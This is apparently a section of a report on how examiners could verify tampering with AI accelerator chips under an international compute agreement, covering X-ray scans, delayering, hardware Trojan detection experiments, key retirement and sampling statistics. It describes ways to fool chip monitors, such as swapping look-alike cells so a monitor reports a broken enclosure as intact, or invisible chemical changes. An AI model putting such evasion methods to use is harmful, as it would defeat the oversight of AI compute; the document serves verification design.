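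The identifier is useful only if somebody has a reliable list to compare it with. Cankaya proposes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, put its production list in a hash tree and publish only the root, so that neither insiders nor governments could secretly change the list later. TSMC has not announced such a plan, and Cankaya infers from standard industry practice that the list exists.

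A chip's natural irregularities could also serve as a fingerprint, as they do for the foil enclosures. In a talk reported in SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security warned that someone who measures a chip thoroughly can sometimes copy its fingerprint. He recommends measuring repeatedly, because a real chip's readings drift a little and a copy's may not drift in the same way. All these methods need a measurement taken before the dispute. It is too late to take one of chip 4817, so an agreement should have both sides record fingerprints when the chips are installed.

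### An example from failure analysis

Engineers who investigate broken chips already combine several of these tests. Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025) compared a faulty Apple phone processor with a working one in *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*.

1. They applied a range of voltages and measured the current. The faulty chip responded like a plain resistor, which suggested a short circuit.
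2. An infrared camera showed a hot spot at one corner of a small component. The good chip had none.
3. They passed 100 microamperes through each chip and mapped the magnetic field with a diamond sensor. In the good chip the current split into two paths, but in the faulty one it all ran to the hot spot.
4. An X-ray scan found a crack at the same place.

Comparing the chip with a good one made the results much more convincing, because the team couldn't otherwise have known that the current should divide. An extra component on an accelerator might show up in the same way if it drew current during the test.

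The experiment is weaker evidence for a treaty than it appears because the team knew which chip was faulty, tested only one faulty chip and one good one, and was looking for an accidental crack that nobody had tried to hide. The tests were also not entirely harmless. The engineers unsoldered both chips from their boards and polished the back of the good one, and they class the X-ray scan as destructive because of the radiation. They also note that magnetic maps could be used to extract secrets from a working chip, so an agreement should allow only simple test signals while the magnetic sensor is in place.

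### How much X-rays show

In most accelerators, the processor and its memory sit on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with wiring that connects them. In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026), Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues scanned an Nvidia Tesla P100, which has this structure, at resolutions of 1.28 and 0.7 micrometres. Even the sharper scan did not show the interposer's wiring clearly. They advise that a feature should be two or three times as large as the resolution, or about 1.4 to 2.1 micrometres for the sharper scan.

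Commercial X-ray scanners typically resolve 0.3 to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by NIST researchers. Their instrument resolved 75 to 80 nanometres on an older kind of chip. Scanning a patch of about 25 by 10 micrometres took just over ten hours, though they think less than two would have been enough. The same job took 240 hours with their previous detector. They thinned the chip to about 12 micrometres before scanning it, so it was no longer intact.

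The main processor die of an H100 covers 814 square millimetres. At two hours a patch, one such instrument would need about 740 years to scan it.

Researchers have produced much sharper images with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that gives off very bright X-rays. Physics Today (2024) reported that a Swiss team reached a resolution of 4 nanometres after 40 hours of measurement, and that an upgrade to the machine could in theory cut the time to one hour. The sample was a fragment of an AMD processor less than 5 micrometres across, according to eeNews Europe. The team later wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

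An X-ray scan of an intact accelerator can reveal an extra chip hidden in the package, a drilled hole or a severed connection, but not a changed transistor, which is far too small for these scanners to resolve.

The laboratory also learns how the maker put the package together, but this matters less because rivals can buy an Nvidia accelerator and scan it themselves, as the P100 study shows. The monitor and its enclosure are more sensitive, and their makers may object to any scan.

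Closed-environment analysis left about a 21% chance that chip 4817's host was guilty. Suppose that tests done with the chip intact find tampering on 60% of the chips that hosts have misused and wrongly report it on 2% of the others. A report of tampering would then raise the chance of guilt to about 89%, and a clean report would lower it to about 10%. The 60% and 2% rates are guesses, and measuring them would require proficiency tests on altered boards.

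### Commercial teardowns

Private firms already examine AI chips and publish their findings, though they usually open the packages to do so. The best-known examples concern Huawei, which American export controls have cut off from the most advanced factories. In October 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights announced that TSMC had made the dies in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. The chips also contained components from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

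A longer version of the story, reposted on a forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, includes TSMC's reply. TSMC said the dies appeared to be ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024. It said it had since stopped making that chip and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. TSMC did not deny making the dies. The dispute was about when it made them and how they reached Huawei, and a teardown is poorly suited to answering those questions. TSMC's production records could settle the date if the dies' identifiers were legible.

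The same story cites an estimate that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million such dies, enough for about 1.45 million accelerators, since each 910C uses two. TechInsights' samples can establish that some of these accelerators contain TSMC dies, but they provide little evidence of what share do. This limitation doesn't matter for a flagged chip, because the question is about that particular chip.

These firms don't need the owner's consent, and no outsider checks their chain of custody or error rates. It is also not always clear where they get the chips. TechPowerUp quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as writing that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired Ascend processors. SemiAnalysis has since opened its own teardown laboratory. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that the laboratory first examined a Huawei phone chip and found that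 its finest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre.

Huawei could dismiss any of these findings as the work of its rival's contractors. A chip laboratory working under an agreement would have to give the host less reason to dismiss its results. It would also have to work faster than TechInsights, whose announcement about the 910C came a year after its work on the die inside. The OPCW's 15 days would be a reasonable deadline for the intact tests, especially since chip factories expect their own failure analysis in about a day, according to Fonseca and colleagues.

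### Staff, money and secrecy

Most of the laboratories in these examples are in North America, Europe and Taiwan. China would have good reason to distrust a panel drawn only from them. Few countries outside the main AI powers and their allies have much experience with leading-edge chips, so disinterested experts are scarce. Switzerland and Singapore, which both have OPCW laboratories, could probably develop the skill, but the United States and China would still know far more about the chips.

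The OPCW lets laboratories from every side qualify and chooses among them. For chips, an American laboratory and a Chinese one could examine the same eight boards, each without knowing the other's result. Each would send a commitment to its findings before either revealed them. If each wrongly reports tampering 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both would wrongly accuse an innocent host 0.25% of the time. They would disagree about an innocent host 9.5% of the time, and a third laboratory would then decide, bringing the total rate of false accusations to about 0.7%. The two laboratories' mistakes may not be independent, though, if they buy the same scanner or use the same faulty reference.

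*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests a jointly governed technical secretariat that would check chip records and ask for access when they looked wrong. The same body could choose the laboratories and prepare the altered boards. Daley also warns that each additional measure of assurance can expose valuable information, so the number of examinations is a political choice as much as a technical one. In the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

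If the challenger pays for each examination, the laboratory has a reason to find something, and if the host pays, it has a reason not to. All parties to the agreement should therefore pay fixed annual contributions, whether or not there are any cases. The proficiency tests would be a modest part of the cost. At $40,000 a board, six boards for each of ten laboratories would cost $2.4 million, and the laboratories could pass the boards on afterwards, since these tests don't destroy them.

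The host can limit what the laboratory takes away by having the work done on its own soil. The IAEA and Japan jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho nuclear site for samples collected there, and the agency also measures uranium enrichment at some plants to avoid shipping samples. The Chemical Weapons Convention also calls for on-site analysis where possible. Everything in the table, including a commercial X-ray scanner, fits in a few rooms. The host keeps its boards, the images stay in the building under both sides' seals, and only a short report in an agreed form leaves.

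The host controls the building, so it could tamper with the power supply or the instruments. The examiners should therefore bring their own and check them every morning against a board from the vault. Those instruments, or at least their drives, would then have to stay in the building. One observer from each side should watch the work, but the challenger's observer should not see the event log or the contents of any firmware block that matches the maker's version.

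No procedure can make analysts forget what they have seen. The agreement could bar them from working for a chip company or an intelligence service for several years afterwards, although this would be hard to enforce against an intelligence service. It is better to limit what they see, and an unpowered board without drives or weights would reveal fairly little worth remembering.

For chip 4817, having two teams examine it on the host's soil looks like the best choice. Both teams might find fresh solder around one power component whose serial number matches the host's purchase records, firmware that matches the maker's version, and nothing in the X-ray scan that the reference chip lacks. Those results would fit the technician's story, but none of these tests would detect altered transistors. The examiners can look for those only by cutting the chip open.

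## Destructive analysis of the chip

Analysts have to take apart chip 4817's processor to examine its transistors, and the processor cannot be reassembled. Whether that is worth doing depends on how reliably they can find a change among billions of parts and on what else they would learn.

### Opening a chip and photographing it

A processor die has transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. Designers build most of it from standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each do one simple job, such as turning a 1 into a 0. A cell library contains a few hundred types, and a design uses many copies of each. Filler cells, which do nothing, take up the gaps.

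Analysts first remove the package to expose the die. According to *CRESS* (2026), a paper on hardware reverse engineering, they then cut across one sample to see how thick its layers are and what they are made of. Next they strip a die one layer at a time and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, because the details are too small for visible light. Each photograph covers a tiny area, so software joins up to a thousand of them into a picture of the layer. Analysts can work out the circuit from the pictures of all the layers.

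Checking a chip against its design can take less work. Analysts can remove silicon from the underside until they reach the lowest layer, where the cells are, and leave the wiring above intact. In photographs of this layer, the small metal contacts that connect cells to the wiring, called vias, appear as bright dots. Most types of cell have their own pattern of dots. Software aligns the photographs with the design file used to make the chip and checks each cell. This shows which cells the chip contains but not how the upper wiring connects them.

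### The Bochum experiment

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few public tests of this method. The researchers looked for hardware Trojans, malicious changes to a chip's circuits. They assumed that the designer was honest and that someone had altered the chip at the factory or in transit.

Moos had designed the four test chips earlier, so the team had both the chips and their design files. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Each file got ten changes at random places, for a total of 40 among 3,410,580 cells. In each file, four changes put a filler cell where the chip had a working one, which imitates an added circuit. The other six put a different working cell from the one on the chip, which imitates a replacement. The analysts,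 who did not know where the changes were, worked in four steps.

1. They stretched the joined-up photographs to fit the design file, because small joining errors had turned the picture into a slight trapezoid.
2. They cut out the image of every cell.
3. Where the file showed a filler cell, they looked for bright dots, which would mean that a working cell was there.
4. Where the file showed a working cell, they compared its image with another cell of the same type on the same chip, and flagged it if the two differed too much.

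| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells checked | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Photography (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Comparison (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

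The sizes in the top row are the names of manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean finer features. The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. The team used a milling machine, a chemical bath and an ordinary electron microscope. The university suggests working in a clean room and using microscopes built for photographing chips.

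Examiners would have recognised all four chips as altered, because one confirmed change is enough. But at 28 nm the software flagged 367 cells, and only seven of them differed from the file. An untouched chip would presumably produce several hundred flags too, so the number of flags is not evidence of alteration until a person has checked each one.

The 28 nm photographs were noisier than the others, and the 28 nm cells are also harder to tell apart. To find out which problem mattered more, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, averaged 50 copies of each type of cell in the same photographs to remove the noise. They then compared the dot patterns of cells with the same width but different functions, scoring them from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average score was about 0.5 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older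 generations. Better microscopes would therefore help only partly, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in newer generations.

The improved software found all 40 of the original changes. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the chips but more on the 65 nm chip, where bright blemishes looked like vias.

### Changes that the photographs don't show

The Bochum team placed its changes at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs with identical dot patterns at 28 nm and one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. The team designed a small processor in which swapping two 28 nm cells gives every program full privileges, though they tested it only in simulation. A similar swap in a chip's monitor might make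 it report a broken enclosure as intact.

Designers can prevent this by leaving the look-alike cells out. Excluding the nine types involved at 28 nm increased the processor's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still swap in one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. This protects only future designs, so it can't make accelerators already on sale easier to check.

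Besides swapping cells, a factory could make the chemical change to the silicon that Cankaya mentions, which would leave every outline and dot the same. Some microscope techniques can reveal such changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect good images of a whole die to be costly. They also concede that there is no practical defence against a factory that is free to do anything.

The software may miss additions to a chip if it was written to find faults. In the trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* (2026), engineers compared a three-dimensional image of a chip with its design, ignoring every place where the design showed nothing. This method can find a missing piece of wire but would overlook an added one, the change examiners of a flagged chip would most want to find.

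### Eighty billion transistors

An H100's main die has about 850 times the area that the Bochum team photographed on its 28 nm chip. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the die's lowest layer. The H100's features are also much finer. If that required pixels half as wide, there would be four times as many, and the work would take about 14 years.

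Larger chips also produce more false alarms. If an average cell has eight transistors, a chip with 80 billion transistors has ten billion cells. At the 28 nm chip's rate of about one false alarm per 4,100 cells, the software would raise about 2.5 million. Checking each for ten seconds would take one person about 6,800 hours. Better software should raise fewer false alarms, but nobody has published a test on a chip close to this scale.

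Microscopes that scan with many electron beams at once are faster. If one with 50 beams worked 50 times as fast, imaging a single layer would take about 100 days instead of 14 years. An article in an earlier issue of *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* (2025) describes removing layers across a complete 10 nm chip with an ion beam and photographing it with a multi-beam microscope. Individual vias were visible in the images. However, some parts of the circuit wore away more slowly than their surroundings and kept remnants of the layer above, and the wires varied so much in brightness that conventional software struggled to trace them. Early attempts with AI looked more promising. The chip's manufacturing process was also about two generations older than the H100's.

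Most published research covers older chips. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Only four dealt with chips of 22 nm or finer, and none with the newest type of transistor, which factories have been making since about 2022. They also tried to reproduce the results of all 30 papers that published their data or software, and succeeded with seven. This record would make it easy for a government to dispute a finding it disliked. Commercial laboratories do examine newer chips, but their public reports tend to give measurements of small areas, not comparisons of a whole die.

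X-rays are still too slow or too coarse to replace the microscope. Even the sharp reconstruction of a 40 nm chip in *BeST* (2026) covered only part of an exposed die and needed a synchrotron.

A comparison of an entire accelerator would therefore take far too long to settle a dispute about one flagged chip.

### Checking only the monitor

Examiners mainly need to know whether they can trust the monitor, which is much smaller than the accelerator. If the monitor were a separate 28 nm chip of about 1 square millimetre, a microscope like Bochum's would photograph it in about a day and a half, and comparing the images with the design would take about four hours. An older chip generation would be safer, because the original Bochum software found every change in the three older generations it was tested on. A monitor that only logs readings doesn't need the fastest transistors, although one that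 also checks the accelerator's calculations might.

Petrie and Aarne also argue for keeping the monitor separate because its designers could then publish its whole design without revealing anything about the accelerator. They suggest building the monitor's logic in a programmable chip, which gets its circuit after it leaves the factory. Their regular structure makes these chips easier to check, and the owner can vary the circuit, so a saboteur at the factory couldn't know which part to alter.

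If the monitor is a block on the accelerator's own die, the analysts still have to destroy the die, but they need to photograph only that block and its connections. The connections matter because even a flawless monitor might not be connected to anything. Baker and colleagues warn that the challenger has to confirm that a security component is part of the working chip and not a decoy. The chip's designer would have to disclose the block and the wiring around it, but could keep the rest of the design secret.

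The analysts' search should depend on who made the chip. Swapping cells requires access, before production, to the design files or to the masks used to print the chip. A host that bought its accelerators from a foreign company probably never had that access. It could still cut or join wires in a finished chip with an ion beam, and photographs of the cells alone might not show this, so the analysts should also strip and photograph the wiring above the monitor. If the host's own companies designed and made the chip, the analysts should examine the cells as closely as the wires and treat the design file as suspect too.

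### Who supplies the design

The comparison needs little design data from the designer. The files that Puschner and colleagues published with *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* contain only the outline of each cell and a code for its type, which is enough to repeat the test because the software compares cells of the same type with one another. The photographs show much more than these files do, so handing over a stripped-down file protects the designer only if the photographs stay in a closed environment.

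The design file has to come from the company that designed the chip or the monitor, and a designer in the host's bloc could supply one that already includes the alteration. The designer should therefore give both sides a commitment to the file before the factory makes the first chip. This stops anyone from changing the file after a dispute begins, but it can't show that the original file was free of alterations.

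To establish that, the challenger's engineers have to both match the design and understand it. Baker and colleagues list checking that a scanned layout agrees with a readable description of what the chip should do as an open problem. According to an article published by the engineering society ASM International, mathematical methods for such checks work well on medium-sized designs but tend to fail on large ones. This is another reason to keep the monitor small.

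An open design would avoid much of the difficulty. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining published designs with microscope images, so that users of a secure processor don't have to trust its manufacturer. Shavit points to OpenTitan, an open security chip project led by Google, and to Caliptra, an open design that Nvidia and AMD, among others, have agreed to build into their products. If a designer refuses to supply any files, analysts can compare the flagged chip with a reference chip, but this won't reveal alterations that both chips share.

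### Design secrets and keys

Cutting up the unpowered chip exposes the maker's design but not the host's weights. As with X-ray scans, the maker loses little if the accelerator is on general sale. Baker and colleagues also note reports that thieves have already taken much of the design of leading AI chips. A company that makes accelerators only for its own data centres has more to lose.

Any key in the chip's fuses is a more serious matter, because whoever recovered it could make another device pass for chip 4817, forge its logs, or read any records that depended on the key. Karadağ and colleagues cite published work in which researchers recovered secret keys from the hardware of programmable chips. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) erases an accelerator's private key when someone tampers with the enclosure.

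The two sides can deal with most of this before anyone touches the die.

1. The chip signs a last random number, to prove which chip it is.
2. The host decrypts anything that depends on the chip's keys, encrypts it again with a new key and deletes the old copies.
3. Both sides sign a notice retiring the chip's keys, with the date and time. Neither accepts a later signature from them.
4. The analysts open the chip.

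Someone who recovered the old key could still backdate a forged log entry, but it would not match the roots the challenger had already received, so the forgery would fail for any period those roots cover. Re-encrypting records is less effective because it does not protect copies a thief has already made. It would be better if no lasting record depended on a chip's own key. The slow power and temperature readings in lodged escrow already meet that condition, because the monitors encrypt them to the panel of key holders.

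Retiring a key doesn't work when every chip of a model shares it, because the other chips still need it. The maker should have to declare any such key beforehand, and the analysts should avoid the part of the die that holds it. Like the foil enclosures, future monitors could derive their keys from physical irregularities instead of storing them. Petrie and Aarne say that scanning equipment can't passively measure such a secret.

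Exposing permanent storage helps the examiners in one respect. Altered firmware can falsely report that it is unaltered, so Baker and colleagues suggest that analysts may have to scan the memory that holds it, though they would limit how much analysts scan.

### One attempt

Karadağ and colleagues write that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, partly because mistakes in preparing a sample are irreversible. Analysts should therefore begin with sister chips, cutting across one to measure its layers and rehearsing the whole procedure on another. They should open chip 4817 only after the rehearsal has worked. At least two more sister chips should stay sealed for a second laboratory or a later dispute.

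Destroying the chip also makes a finding hard to verify. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on secure processors, raises the questions of how to confirm an analyst's claim once the chip is gone and how to link a half-destroyed chip to its identity. The notes leave both open but suggest doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount.

A recount with one observer from each side would suit a secret chip better. Both observers read the chip's identifier just before the analysts open it and keep the die in view from then on. The microscope's computer hashes each photograph as it is taken and immediately sends the hash to both sides, so any later retouching would be detectable. If something odd appears, the analysts stop and leave that area for the second laboratory.

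Photographs may show a gap in a wire beside the monitor that the challenger calls sabotage and the host blames on the laboratory scraping too deep. Scraping tends to damage whatever is nearby, whereas a deliberate cut should damage only one wire. Analysts can also check the same spot on a sister chip. If the wire there is whole and the wires around the gap are undamaged, the host's explanation looks weak. The laboratory should also report how many cells it could compare, because a row hidden by dust can't be counted as clean or altered.

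The Bochum team's method of changing the design file instead of the chip is an inexpensive way to test the laboratory. A neutral engineer could plant 40 false entries in the file and give both sides a commitment to the list. The laboratory would report every mismatch without knowing which were planted. If it found 37 of the 40, both sides would have a measured detection rate for that chip, at least for changes of the planted kind. If it found only 10, its finding that the rest of the chip was clean would be weak evidence.

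Both sides should have to consent before the chip is cut. The host loses a valuable board and the board's maker loses some secrecy, while the challenger gives up any test it has not yet run. If the examiners want the design file, its owner must also agree. The agreement should settle these permissions, and how to compensate an innocent host, at the time the chips are installed.

There is little reason to cut chip 4817 if its identity checks and solder fit the host's account. Six hours is probably too little time to take a processor off its board, rework its wiring and put it back. A cheating host would more likely have swapped in a board prepared earlier, and the identity checks are meant to detect such a swap. Cutting would be justified if those checks failed.

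### How many chips to cut

Examiners may also cut chips to find out whether a host or a factory has altered others. If a fraction f of the chips are altered and the examiners dissect k at random, the chance that they include at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a fraction f of the chips are altered, the chance that k dissected chips are all sound is (1 − f)^k. When 1% are altered, 100 dissections have a 63% chance of including an altered chip, and 300 have a 95% chance. In the 10,000-chip cluster, 300 dissections would destroy 3% of the accelerators. At $40,000 a board, with one accelerator taken from each, the hardware alone would cost $12 million.

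Aarne and Petrie apply the same formula at the factory. They would test a random one in a thousand finished devices, so if a batch had 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Because imaging is expensive, they would photograph only some of the sampled devices in detail, which lowers the chance of photographing an altered one.

The formula also assumes that analysts recognise every altered chip they cut. If they recognise only a fraction d of them, f becomes f × d. With 1% of chips altered and half of those recognised, 300 dissections have a 78% chance of revealing at least one. If the alteration uses look-alike cells or changed chemistry, d may be close to zero, and no practical number of dissections would be enough.

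The fraction of chips altered, f, depends heavily on who altered them. A factory that changes a mask alters every chip printed from it, so dissecting one or two is enough if the change is visible at all. A host that reworks finished chips one by one alters far fewer, and finding them by dissection is expensive. Inspecting enclosures is cheaper and destroys nothing, so examiners should use dissection mostly to check production runs.

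Neither side should be able to steer the choice of chips. The host and the challenger can each commit to a random number, then reveal both, add them and use the last four digits of the sum to pick a chip between 0000 and 9999. The workshop notes also propose letting whistleblowers name chips for analysis if they put down a deposit, which could raise f well above its average for the cluster. The examiners should take each chosen chip into joint custody before the host can replace it.
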